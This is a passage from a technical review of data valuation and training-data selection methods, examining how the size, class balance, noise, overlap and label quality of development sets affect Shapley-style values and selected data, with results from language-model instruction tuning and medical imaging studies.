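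The figures in the table overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because the image features came from a network already trained on the correct labels of all 50,000 training images, and no real project would have those labels. But CAVA also did well on CIFAR-10 with features from CLIP, a general image model that was not trained on these labels. CAVA's AUROC was 0.994 with 2,000 dev images and still 0.978 with 50 (five per class).

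I would not expect five images per class to be enough for skin lesions.

Label errors planted in pictures of ships and aeroplanes are easy to recognise from a few good examples, while real mistakes in medical labels tend to be between conditions that look alike. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on label errors that reviewers had found in a public collection of 16,577 skin photographs, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.58. Those detectors used no dev set, so the result shows that the task is hard but doesn't show how many dev examples it would take. Most experiments on dev sets use small tabular data sets and flip labels at random, which avoids this difficulty.

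### A small change in the class mix

In the third experiment, Jahagirdar and colleagues used a training set of 200 Census records, with equal numbers in each class, and varied the class ratio of a 200-example dev set. At 105 to 95, training points from the dev set's larger class already had higher Data Shapley values on average, and the difference grew as the ratio became more uneven.

Such a small change can matter because a data value is often a small difference between two larger effects. Suppose a typical training point raises recall by 0.4 percentage points for its own class and lowers it by 0.3 for the other. With a balanced dev set, its value is half the difference, or 0.05 points. With a ratio of 105 to 95, a point from the larger class is worth

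$$0.525 \times 0.4 - 0.475 \times 0.3 = 0.0675,$$

and a point from the smaller class is worth 0.0325. Swapping five dev examples has made one class worth twice as much as the other.

Chance alone often produces this much imbalance. If the population is evenly split, slightly more than half of all random dev sets of 200 are at least as uneven as 105 to 95. Analysts can prevent this by drawing a fixed number of examples from each class, which takes no extra work if they know the classes before choosing the examples.

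Experimenters who fix the number of development examples from each class still have to choose those numbers. Most people in the Census data earn less than $50,000, so a development set that matches the population favours training points from that group, while a balanced set doesn't match the population. Adding more examples won't settle the choice, because the right mix depends on what the model is for.

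When the classes in the development set are unbalanced, removing low-valued data can also harm the rarer class. Naggita and LaChance valued data on climate simulations, 91.3% of which had run successfully. The failed simulations tended to get lower Shapley values, so removing the lowest-valued data made the classes even more unbalanced. The training data were unbalanced too, so the development set was probably not the only cause.

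### A contributor whose data overlap the dev set

The fourth experiment values whole data sources instead of single records. Jahagirdar and colleagues split Census data at random into five sources of different sizes. With an independent dev set, the largest source had the highest value, which makes sense because all five come from the same population. When they made the dev set overlap with the fourth source, that source had a very high value at 75% and 100% overlap.

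A model usually gets a dev example right if it has trained on that example, so the source that supplied the example gets credit for a memorised answer. A contributor who knows the dev set could exploit this to earn more at the others' expense.

The result at 50% overlap is harder to explain. The largest source fell to a very low value, while the second and fifth rose sharply. Memorisation gives no obvious reason for these changes, because none of the three was the source that overlapped with the dev set, and all were random samples of the same population. Chance differences between dev sets may be responsible, but testing this would take repeated draws at each level of overlap. Jahagirdar and colleagues describe this as a toy experiment.

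The training and dev sets can overlap by accident. Gröger and colleagues report a near-duplicate rate of 21% in their skin collection. If an analyst splits such a collection at random, two photographs of the same lesion can easily end up in different sets, and the one in the training set will look more valuable than it is. Enlarging the dev set from the same collection would add more duplicates. The analyst needs to search for matches between the two sets or split the data by patient.

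### Noise in the dev inputs

Shen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features, as someone might do to protect privacy, and kept the dev labels unchanged. They used KNN-Shapley, first on artificial two-dimensional data and then on real data sets. As the noise increased, the average value fell, the values moved closer together, and fewer were positive.

The average value falls partly because the values must add up to a total (the efficiency property), and noise that makes dev examples harder to classify lowers that total.

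The changes in individual values come from neighbour reordering: moving a dev example changes which training points are nearest to it, and so which ones get most of the credit and blame. In the earlier example with $K = 1$, the training points are A at 1 (plus), B at 2 (minus) and C at 4 (plus), and the dev example d2 is a minus at 2.4. If noise moves d2 to 3.1, C becomes its nearest neighbour:

| | A | B | C |
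|---|---|---|---|
| d2 at 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d2 at 3.1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Average with d1, before | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Average with d1, after | 5/12 | 1/6 | **−1/12** |

B loses more than half its value and C becomes harmful, although no label has changed.

Shen and colleagues find that the effect of noise depends on where the dev example lies. Near a class boundary, its neighbours have mixed labels, so noise makes positive and negative contributions cancel and brings the values closer together. Away from a boundary, noise mainly reduces the number of positive values. In a test with two dev examples, noise reduced the number of training points with positive values by about 700 when both examples were away from the boundary, and by about 500 and 300 in the other two combinations.

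It isn't clear how much harm this does. If every value shrinks by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. Fewer positive values could even help someone who deletes every point with a negative value, since Yang and colleagues found that KNN-Shapley gives positive values to many harmful points. The results describe only the distribution of the values, so they do not show that models trained on the selected data get worse.

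The proposed correction separates boundary from non-boundary dev examples by the mix of labels among their five nearest training points. It stretches each group's scores until their spread matches the spread without noise, combines them, and adds a constant so that the share of positive values matches the original. On artificial data and six real data sets, the corrected values had nearly the same spread and share of positives as the clean ones. This is weak evidence for the correction, because it sets the share of positives directly and adjusts the spread towards its target. The correction also can't restore the original order of training points in either group's scores.

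A larger practical problem is that the correction needs figures from the clean dev set, and anyone who has that set can use it directly. The method might still suit a data market that keeps its clean examples private and publishes a noisy copy with a few summary figures. Without those figures, collecting more dev examples with the same noise would estimate the shifted values more precisely but not correct them.

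### Mistakes and disagreement in expert labels

Trusted labels are often open to dispute. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a hate-speech data set from TikTok whose trusted labels were majority votes by crowd workers. An independent expert relabelled 120 of the items without seeing the votes and agreed with the majority on 88.3%. Agreement rose to 96.3% on items where the crowd had been unanimous, so most disputes were about items that had already divided the crowd.

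The effect of wrong labels depends on where they fall. Take a two-class problem in which annotators mislabel a share $e_0$ of class 0 and $e_1$ of class 1, regardless of what the examples look like. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the class shares and $r_0$ and $r_1$ the model's recall on each class, expected accuracy on the mistaken labels is

$$\text{constant} + (1 - 2e_0)\,\pi_0 r_0 + (1 - 2e_1)\,\pi_1 r_1.$$

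When the two error rates are equal, every expected data value shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. If the 11.7% disagreement in the TikTok data consisted entirely of label errors with equal rates, the factor would be 0.77. The sampling error would stay about the same, so a dev set with roughly 70% more examples would make up for the wrong labels and rank the points as reliably as a perfectly labeled one.

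More labels from the same annotators can't make up for errors that are more common in one class, because the new labels would repeat them. Suppose annotators miss 20% of melanomas but never mislabel a harmless mole. Melanoma recall then gets only 60% of its proper weight. For a development set with 100 of each, this has the same effect on the expected ranking as replacing the set with one of 75 melanomas and 125 moles, a much bigger shift than 105 to 95.

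*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) shows that a perfect classifier still has the highest expected accuracy on mistaken labels if the mistakes depend only on the true class and the right label is still the most common one for each class. Data values, however, come from comparisons between imperfect models, and uneven errors can change which of those scores higher. Real mistakes also tend to cluster on ambiguous examples, which breaks the assumption that they depend only on the true class. In the example with A, B and C, a single disputed label near the boundary changed B from being tied for the highest value to being the only harmful point.

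Few experiments have put realistic expert mistakes into a development set and recalculated the data values. The nearest evidence comes from Gröger and colleagues, who had three experts judge whether the labels of 400 skin photographs were clearly wrong. The experts agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a majority judged 33 labels wrong. Gröger and colleagues then re-evaluated four error detectors, leaving out one expert at a time. The best detector's AUROC was 0.56 with all three experts and between 0.56 and 0.60 with two, and it ranked first each time.

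This changed the labels used to grade the detectors, not the labels used to calculate data values. The small sample limits it even as a test of grading. When Gröger and colleagues resampled both experts and photographs, the 95% interval ran from 0.44 to 0.67 for the best detector and from 0.34 to 0.53 for the worst, so the order could easily be due to chance.

The rule for leaving out an expert also hides much of the disagreement. When one of the three experts was left out, a label counted as wrong only if both of the others had called it wrong. A label that only one expert had called wrong therefore counted as correct in every version of the test. A dev set with a single annotator would lack this protection, because that person's verdict alone would decide each label.

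## Experiments that test the selected data on fresh examples

Different scores can lead to similar models, as they did on the Census data, so unstable scores don't prove that a selection is bad. The direct test is to select data using one set of trusted examples, train a model on the selection, and evaluate the model on another set.

### What a fair test needs

The experimenter first splits the trusted examples into a dev set and a test set, keeping each group of near-duplicates, and all photographs of the same patient, in the same set. The experimenter should use the dev set or a third set to choose settings such as the cut-off or the number of training steps, because a test set used to make any choice is no longer fresh.

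A model can do worse on the test set simply because those examples happen to be harder. Random subsets of the same size correct for this, since nobody used the dev set to choose them. If $S$ is the selected subset and $R$ a random one, the gains from selection are

$$G_{\text{dev}} = u_{\text{dev}}(S) - \mathbb{E}[u_{\text{dev}}(R)], \qquad G_{\text{test}} = u_{\text{test}}(S) - \mathbb{E}[u_{\text{test}}(R)],$$

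and $G_{\text{dev}} - G_{\text{test}}$ measures the overfitting. Suppose the selected data give 85% accuracy on the dev set and 80% on the test set, while random subsets average 78% and 77%. The gain is 7 points on the dev set and 3 on the test set. Four points of the apparent gain are overfitting, but the selection is still worth having. If both gains are near zero, the scores have failed for some other reason, and a larger dev set may not help.

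The test set has to be large enough to detect the gain. With 100 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy can be 5 points, which is too large to detect a 3-point gain. It also helps to train one model on all the data and another on the dev set alone, since either may beat the model trained on the selected data. Few published experiments include all of this, and many report only one of the two gains.

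### Buying data for a regression

Lu and colleagues tested several valuation methods in a simulated market of 1,000 equally priced data points. They used each method to choose which points to buy for a regression that would predict a buyer's test data. They repeated this for 100 buyers and a range of budgets, and varied the number of features and the size of the dev set. Methods that used a dev set had high test errors when there were many features or few dev examples, and some did worse than random selection. In the extreme case of a single dev example, a method would select data resembling that example, and the regression would learn little about anything else.

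High test error alone doesn't establish overfitting, because a method with uninformative scores would also produce it. Lu and colleagues compare test errors between methods rather than comparing dev gains with test gains. The pattern of test errors is better evidence of overfitting, since it fits the $\sigma^2 d/m$ rate in their lower bound.

They also used real medical data, with 100 dev examples for each method that needed them. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better:

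| Task (points for sale) | Random | KNN-Shapley | LAVA | Data-OOB | DAVED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hospital stay (1,000) | 301.0 | 175.7 | 190.9 | 169.7 | 206.7 |
| Length of hospital stay (35,000) | 283.7 | 229.6 | 417.3 | 215.6 | 171.4 |
| Bone age from X-rays (12,000) | 1,309.1 | 1,387.0 | 1,867.5 | 1,020.3 | 785.2 |
| Skin tone from photographs (15,000) | 1.49 | 1.82 | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
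| Ratings from drug reviews (3,500) | 21.4 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

DAVED is Lu and colleagues' own method. Data-OOB, an earlier method that doesn't use a dev set, beat random selection on every task. On the bone-age task, the four dev-set methods that could run at that size all did worse than random selection.

The number of features can't be the whole explanation. The X-ray and photograph embeddings have 512 features and the hospital records have only 48, which fits the theory. But the drug review embeddings have at least 768 features, and every dev-set method tested on them beat random selection.

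The purchases were also very small. The hospital results average over budgets of 1 to 10 training points, and the image and text results over budgets of 1 to 100. All of these budgets are smaller than the number of features in the main comparison on real data, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution and the fitted model can depend heavily on a single point. This problem is much milder for someone deleting the worst tenth of a large training set.

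### A selection rule without dev labels

DAVED comes from the statistical theory of experimental design, which concerns how to choose measurements before knowing their results. It treats the label as a linear function of the features plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the selected points vary in enough directions for least squares to have a unique solution, the expected squared error on a query $x$ is

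$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2\, x^\top \Big(\sum_{j \in S} x_j x_j^\top\Big)^{-1} x.$$

The first term is noise in the query's own label, which no selection can remove. The second is large when the query lies in a direction along which the selected data vary little. Neither term contains a label, so the platform can minimise the average error over a buyer's queries before anyone knows their labels.

Suppose there are two groups of patients, the model estimates a separate mean for each, and the buyer can afford ten training points. With $k$ points from the first group, the avoidable error is $\sigma^2/k$ for queries from that group and $\sigma^2/(10-k)$ for queries from the second. If all the queries come from the first group, the buyer should buy all ten points from it. If three-quarters of them do, the best split is six points from the first group and four from the second, which gives an average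 avoidable error of $0.1875\,\sigma^2$, compared with $0.2\,\sigma^2$ for an even split.

Finding the best subset exactly is too slow in general, so DAVED gives each point a weight and improves the weights step by step. At each step it scores training point $j$, with price $c_j$, by

$$\frac{1}{c_j}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(x_i^\top P\, x_j\right)^2,$$

where the $x_i$ are the $m$ queries and $P$ is the inverse matrix from the error formula, recalculated with the current weights. It moves some weight to the top-scoring point, updates $P$ and repeats. It then samples points according to their weights until the budget runs out. Sellers can calculate the scores themselves, so they don't have to reveal their data before a sale.

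A faster version scores every point once and buys the highest-scoring ones. It is less reliable. With 35,000 hospital records for sale, its error was 659.9, more than twice that of random selection.

DAVED can't overfit dev labels because it doesn't use any, but it assumes that the sellers' labels follow the same rule as the buyer's, which people with an expert-annotated dev set usually doubt. In the skin case, DAVED would give a web picture the same score whether its label was "melanoma" or "harmless mole". Lu and colleagues tested noisy labels, with more noise on cheaper data, and one of the two versions of DAVED had the lowest error in every comparison. This result is encouraging for scattered errors, but the method does not protect against a seller who mislabels a whole class.

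DAVED also has an advantage in this comparison that a general-purpose model wouldn't have, because it selects data using the features of the test cases themselves, while the other methods use 100 different examples from the same source. The comparison is fair for a patient who wants one X-ray read. But Lu and colleagues recommend selecting for only one to eight queries at a time because errors rise with more, so their results provide little evidence about buying data for a model that must serve thousands of future patients.

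### When Shapley selection is no better than random

Selection can also fail on the dev set itself. Wang and colleagues study rules that use only the exact Shapley values to decide which of two subsets has the higher utility. They score a rule by adding its worst-case chance of being right when the first subset is at least as good to its worst-case chance when the second is better. A coin flip scores 1, and they prove that no such rule can score higher if any utility function is possible.

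The reason is that $n$ values can't hold all the information in the utilities of $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. Wang and colleagues give an example with three clients and a dev set drawn equally from sources A, B and C. In one scenario, each client has data from a different source, so any two clients together reach an accuracy of 2/3. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and client 3 has data from C. Clients 1 and 2 together still reach 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 reach 1. All three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios, so we can't tell from the values that clients 1 and 3 are a better pair than clients 1 and 2 in the second. The same limit applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

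None of this depends on the size of the dev set. The proof assumes exact values, and the example would be the same with a million dev examples. There may be no gain on the dev set at all, so this isn't overfitting.

Shapley selection does work when the utility has the form

$$u(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function. Wang and colleagues call these monotonically transformed modular functions. Each training point adds a fixed amount $w_i$, whatever else is in the subset, and $f$ turns the total into a performance score. Shapley values rank the points in the order of their $w_i$, so the top $k$ points are the best subset of size $k$, for every $k$.

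The utility of a kernel classifier evaluated on one dev example has this form. Each training point votes for its own label with a weight that depends on its similarity to the dev example, and the utility is 1 if the right label wins. Accuracy over many dev examples is an average of such functions, which generally doesn't have this form.

Mixtures of clean and bad data are another favourable case. If replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the utility, the $k$ clean points form a best subset of size $k$, and ranking by Shapley value finds it. Wang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, flipping different shares of the labels. For each subset size, they compared the Shapley selection with 50,000 random subsets. On clean data, the Shapley selection was slightly better or worse than the average random subset and far below the best one. With many flipped labels, it came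 close to the best random subset or beat it.

The scores for all of these subsets come from the same dev set that was used to compute the Shapley values. Overfitting to that set would raise the scores, so it can't explain the poor results on clean data. The good results on noisy data have not been tested on fresh examples. The best of 50,000 random subsets was also chosen by its dev set score, which is partly luck, so its lead over the Shapley selection would probably shrink on new data.

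To predict whether Shapley selection will work, Wang and colleagues fit a function of the favourable form to the utilities of sampled subsets. The function is a small neural network that adds one learned weight per training point and passes the total through an increasing function. They measure its squared error on other subsets and divide by the variance of the utility, so 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is no better than predicting the average. Sampling methods for Shapley values already train models on thousands of subsets, so the check requires no additional subsets.

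Wang and colleagues made 200 versions of each data set, with up to half the labels flipped, and found that a better fit went with a better selection. When the fit was poor, the results varied too much to predict. The researchers are less confident about comparing fits across different kinds of data.

A related theorem bounds the error of the best possible fit. If each point's membership in a random subset is changed with a probability of 10%, and the utilities of the old and new subsets have a correlation of 0.95, the best fit has a scaled error of at most 0.14. Measuring this correlation is useful before spending money on Shapley values for data selection, but it does not protect against overfitting. When the fit is good, the values predict dev-set performance well, so a selector can use them to fit the dev set more closely.

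Tian and colleagues keep the Shapley values but stop adding them up across dev examples. Their method, NASH, builds the selection $M$ one point at a time to maximise

$$\sum_{v \in D} -\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(u_v)\Big).$$

The exponential gives diminishing returns on each dev example. Let $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the points chosen so far have a total value of 3 on one dev example and 0 on another. A new point worth 1 on the first example would raise the objective by 0.03, while one worth 0.6 on the second would raise it by 0.45. NASH would therefore pick the second point, although ordinary Shapley selection would pick the first.

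On data without added noise, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every subset size in Tian and colleagues' main experiments. This is good evidence that ignoring overlap between training points was a large part of the problem. But the reported accuracy is on the validation set, and a method that tracks individual dev examples has more opportunity to overfit them, so the size of NASH's gain on fresh data is uncertain.

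### Choosing training data for language models

Developers often train a language model on pairs of instructions and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. They may have millions of such pairs but only a few examples of the task they care about. These few examples are the dev set, which most papers call a query set.

Much of the recent work builds on LESS, a method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues published in 2024. LESS first trains the model briefly on a random part of the pool and saves several versions along the way. For each version, it calculates how a training step on each candidate would change the model, and which changes would reduce the loss on the target examples. To save memory, it does this for a small set of added weights and compresses the results. The score of candidate $i$, in the form that *DeGMatch* (2026) describes, is essentially

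$$\max_t \sum_c \eta_c \cos\left(\bar g_{t,c},\, \Gamma_{i,c}\right).$$

Here $c$ runs over the saved versions and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. $\Gamma_{i,c}$ is the training update from the candidate, with its sign set so it can be compared with a gradient, and $\bar g_{t,c}$ is the average gradient of the target examples in subtask $t$. A candidate scores high if training on it would push the model in a direction that helps with at least one subtask. The score is close to an influence function without the Hessian. In the original work, LESS kept the top 5% of the pool, or 13,533 examples.

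Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared LESS with eight other ways of choosing data, including random selection. One of them, RDS+, compares the internal representations that the language model produces for each candidate and target example. Each target example then takes turns picking its most similar remaining candidate. For every task, Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, trained Llama 2 7B, and tested it on separate questions. Random selection here takes equal numbers from each source in the pool:

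| Task | Target examples | Test examples | Random | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 285 | 14,042 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | 1,319 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 81 | 6,511 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 9 | 5,077 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Codex (programming) | 16 | 148 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
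| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 500 | 10,570 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 50 | 755 | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | | | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

Selection with very few target examples can clearly improve performance on fresh questions. When RDS+ selected data from a pool of 5.8 million using eight target examples, the trained model scored 33.9 on GSM8K, about twice the score from random selection. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ picked more step-by-step reasoning data for GSM8K and more programming data for Codex, so its decisions about individual training examples weren't separate. Eight target examples can't support thousands of separate decisions, but they may well be enough to choose between kinds of data, even if they are too few to rank individual mathematics problems.

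The test is slightly less independent than it looks, because on GSM8K, BBH and TyDiQA the target examples also appear as demonstrations in the test prompts. The test questions are new, but part of the gain may depend on using those same demonstrations.

Several methods did worse than random selection, and overfitting can't explain most of these failures. The three worst averages came from methods that score candidates by how well the model predicts them and use no target examples. On Codex, LESS did use target examples and scored 8 points below random selection. With only 148 test problems, each score has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so the gap could be due to overfitting, chance or both.

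### Lower loss on the target examples, but not always better answers

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) examined overfitting more closely by measuring both loss on the target examples and performance on separate test questions. Each task had 8 to 81 target examples, and the study selected 500 to 10,000 training examples. When candidates were selected for each target example in turn, LESS scores gave the lowest target loss on all five tasks but the best test performance on only three. RDS+ was best on GSM8K, and random selection was competitive on Codex with larger budgets.

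In another experiment, they sorted candidates into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained a model on 500 from each group. With LESS, the nearest group gave the lowest target loss. The nearest group according to an ordinary sentence-embedding model had a much higher target loss but gave better test results on four of the five tasks.

Overfitting could produce this result, but so could the difference between the target and test measures. The target measure is the probability that the model gives to a reference answer, while the test measure is usually whether the model's own final answer is right. A model can improve on one without improving on the other, even on the same questions. Measuring the loss on the test questions as well would distinguish the two explanations.

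The results also depend on the model and the pool. LESS remained closely connected to target loss when Nayak and colleagues changed the model or the pool, but its connection to test performance was weaker in newer models. With a different pool, embedding methods matched or beat LESS. Random selection often caught up as more examples were selected, partly because any two large selections from the same pool overlap. In some settings, no selection improved on the model without further training.

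*LESSER* (2026), which replaces the gradients in LESS with output-layer gradients that take less compute, adds a possible reason why random data do so well. Across 20 model-task combinations, most of the raw similarity between the gradients of different selections came from a direction shared by typical training batches. Training on almost any data in the pool may therefore give a model much of what it would learn from selected data.

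Nayak and colleagues prove that the test loss is at most the distance between the selected data and the target examples, plus the distance between the target and test examples, plus the training error and some further terms. Selection can reduce the first distance but not the second, so matching the training data more closely to eight unrepresentative target examples does not make those examples more representative.

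The bound offers no guarantee at this scale, though. To hold with probability $1-2\delta$, it requires the number of target examples to exceed a constant times $\delta^{-(d'+2)}$, where $d'$ is larger than the dimension of the data. For 90% confidence and data with only three dimensions, the required number is more than three million times the constant.

### Optimising the selection directly

LESS scores each candidate once. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the selection repeatedly to reduce the target loss. They train a model on a random selection, then calculate for each training example how the final target loss would change if that example had slightly more weight. This derivative, called a metagradient, accounts for the whole training run. For a random share of the examples, they add a copy if the metagradient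 is negative or remove one if it is positive, then train again.

The metagradient method should be especially prone to overfitting, so Engstrom and colleagues keep a second set of task examples for choosing settings such as the number of rounds. They compared the method with LESS on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using test questions separate from the target examples. Training on the whole pool gave 35.2% on BBH and 41.2% on MMLU. LESS reached 35.2% and 41.8%, and the metagradient method reached 36.7% and 42.5%. The gains are modest, and the standard error of a single BBH score is about 0.6 points.

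Engstrom and colleagues report signs of overfitting during the optimisation. They point out that it sets 270,679 counts, one per training example, to reduce the loss on only a handful of target examples. The final gains are still positive, so some of the improvement carried over to new questions.

Engstrom and colleagues also chose pretraining data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The DataComp-small competition fixes the pool of web data and the training procedure, and scores each entry on 38 benchmarks. They built their target set from non-test examples, such as ImageNet's training images, where a benchmark had them. Their entry beat the previous best by about as much as that entry had beaten randomly chosen data.

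This test uses fresh examples from the same benchmarks the data was selected to match, so a model trained on that data should do well on it. The competition score doesn't measure whether the model has become better or worse at anything else.

### Effects on tasks that nobody targeted

The published gains for LESS and the metagradient method are on the tasks they targeted, and Nayak and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on selected data might harm performance on unrelated tasks. Ivison and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They used RDS+ to choose one large training set for all seven of their tasks, then repeated the selection with target examples only from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult requests to chatbots.

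Selecting 326,000 examples from the pool of 5.8 million with Arena Hard as the target gave an average score of 50.4 on the seven tasks. Targeting those tasks directly gave 50.9, and random selection gave 47.5. Ivison and colleagues conclude that selecting with a high-quality target set yields data that also work for unseen tasks.

Their second pool doesn't support that conclusion. Here they chose 939,000 examples and trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B:

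| Task | Random | RDS+, targeting these tasks | RDS+, targeting Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 72.4 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| BBH | 68.6 | 66.6 | 59.7 |
| Codex | 87.2 | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| TyDiQA | 68.8 | 72.1 | 49.4 |
| SQuAD | 87.4 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
| Average | 74.7 | 76.1 | 67.3 |

Targeting Arena Hard produced the best score on AlpacaEval, which also consists of open-ended requests, but lowered scores on TyDiQA and SQuAD by about 20 points. A developer who tested only on fresh chatbot requests would have judged the selection a clear success. More target examples from Arena Hard would not have prevented the losses, but a few examples of each neglected task probably would have helped, since RDS+ did well on TyDiQA and SQuAD when it had target examples for them.

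*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) presents a selection method that aims to control how much performance changes on tasks outside the target. Its experiments compare this method with LESS, random selection and training on the whole pool. The gradient-based methods all use the same compressed gradients, so differences between them come from the selection rule.

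## Applied studies in medicine and in language-model training

Real training data doesn't come with a list of known errors, as it does when researchers plant them, so checking a valuation method means inspecting the examples it marks or retraining without them and measuring the effect. The dev sets in applied work are also further from the ideal, because experts seldom label them for this purpose. The "trusted" labels have come from text-mining software, a laboratory assay, crowdworkers and other language models.

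### Chest X-rays with text-mined labels

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, scored 2,000 chest X-rays by how much each helped a model detect pneumonia. The images came from ChestX-ray14, a large public collection whose labels were extracted from radiologists' reports by a program. The 500 development images and 610 test images came from the same collection and had the same kind of label. No expert labelled the development set, and radiologists only checked the results at the end.

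Tang and colleagues used CheXNet, a neural network for reading chest X-rays, to convert each image into 1,024 numbers, and trained logistic regressions on them. They estimated Shapley values by sampling, with accuracy on the development set as the utility. Of the training images, 41.5% had negative values. Removing the lowest-valued images first raised accuracy and recall on the test set, while removing the highest-valued first lowered accuracy. Removing images at random or by their leave-one-out values made little difference. The test labels, like the training labels, were text-mined, so the improvement is partly in agreement with the text-mining program, which may or may not mean better detection of pneumonia.

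The radiologists' review is stronger evidence. Three radiologists, all of them authors of the study, relabelled 300 training images without seeing the original labels or the values. The majority decided, and Tang and colleagues left out images without an agreed label:

| | 100 lowest-valued | 100 random | 100 highest-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally labelled pneumonia | 13 | 5 | 100 |
| Original label wrong | **65** | 20 | 22 |
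| Wrongly labelled pneumonia | 13 | 4 | 22 |
| Wrongly labelled free of pneumonia | 52 | 16 | 0 |

A radiologist who starts at the bottom of this ranking finds wrong labels about three times as fast as one who checks at random. The case for deleting every image with a negative value is much weaker. If 20% of all labels were wrong, as in the random sample, the training set had about 400 wrong labels, but 830 images had negative values. Even if those 830 images included every wrong label, more than half of them would be correctly labeled.

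Some of those correctly labelled images may also have hurt the model's performance. Pneumonia made up 10% of the training set and 50% of the dev set, so another healthy X-ray could push the model further towards predicting "no pneumonia" too often. The same imbalance helps explain why the 100 most valuable images all had the pneumonia label, including the 22 for which it was wrong. All 22 showed some abnormality. Ten had the cloudy patches that are an important sign of pneumonia, and the others had different problems, such as a mass.

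The dev set worked even though its labels were poor. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier inspection of ChestX-ray14 in which only half of the pneumonia labels were correct, and in their own random sample, 16 of the 95 "no pneumonia" labels were wrong. With those error rates, a perfect reader of X-rays would agree with only about two-thirds of the labels in a balanced dev set. The remaining signal was evidently enough to find many gross errors, so finding them doesn't always require expert labels.

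Expert labels may be necessary when errors follow a pattern. If the text-mining program often labels other lung abnormalities as pneumonia, the dev set contains the same mistake, and training images that teach it to the model get high values. This would explain the 22 valuable but mislabelled images. Tang and colleagues suggest other explanations: CheXNet's features may not separate pneumonia well from other abnormalities, or logistic regression may be too simple. Recomputing the values against a few hundred images labelled by radiologists would help decide between these explanations.

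Tang and colleagues repeated the valuation three times, once with features from another network, once with a small neural network in place of logistic regression, and once with new dev and test sets of the same sizes. The values correlated highly with the originals each time, and removing images had similar effects. This is more reassuring than the unstable Census values that Jahagirdar and colleagues found with 200 dev examples. But the new dev set came from the same collection and also had text-mined labels, so the third repeat could reveal an unlucky sample but not a labelling mistake common to both sets.

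### One validation slide at a time

A study of tumour tissue shows what can happen when the source of the dev set changes. In *An initial game-theoretic assessment of enhanced tissue preparation and imaging protocols*, Fatemi, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict, from images of colorectal tumours, how active 1,000 genes were at thousands of spots in the tissue. The labels came from a laboratory assay that measures gene activity at each spot, rather than from annotators.

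Fatemi and colleagues wanted to know whether better slide preparation was worth paying for. Tissue from four training patients went through a traditional protocol, with manual staining and lower-resolution scanning, and tissue from another eight went through an enhanced protocol, with automated staining and higher-resolution scanning. For the dev set, they cut two neighbouring slices from one further patient's tumour and prepared one to match each protocol. They then valued the training samples against each slice separately, using the average AUROC for telling high from low gene activity as the utility.

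When valued against the enhanced slide, the enhanced training samples generally had higher values, and the traditional ones were more often negative (P = 0.028). The order reversed when the samples were valued against the traditional slide (P = 0.004). That is the lowest P-value an exact two-sided rank test can give when comparing four samples with eight, so every traditional sample must have outranked every enhanced one. The tissue was almost the same in both slides, so changing how the laboratory prepared and scanned it was enough to reverse the ranking.

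The purchasing advice also changed with the slide used for evaluation. The enhanced samples gave more value for money when judged on the enhanced slide, but the traditional samples did on the traditional slide, even though they cost more.

A laboratory that will go on using the traditional protocol might conclude that it should buy traditional training samples. The performance of the full models points the other way:

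| Training samples | AUROC on the enhanced slide | AUROC on the traditional slide |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional only | 0.678 | 0.641 |
| Enhanced only | 0.833 | 0.720 |
| Both | 0.822 | 0.708 |

The samples with the highest values did not produce the best model. Even on the traditional slide, the model trained on enhanced samples was clearly better, and adding the traditional samples made it slightly worse. This may be partly because there were twice as many enhanced patients, and partly because the Shapley value gives a lot of weight to small subsets. A traditional sample could be very useful to a model trained on only one or two others, but useless or harmful to one already trained on eight enhanced samples.

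The dev slides also contain less information than the small standard errors of these AUROCs imply. The standard errors are only 0.002 or 0.003 because Fatemi and colleagues calculated them by resampling thousands of spots. All of the spots came from one man in his eighties with a tumour on the left side of the colon, so the dev set has a sample size of one for questions about future patients.

### Alzheimer's disease and an independent cohort

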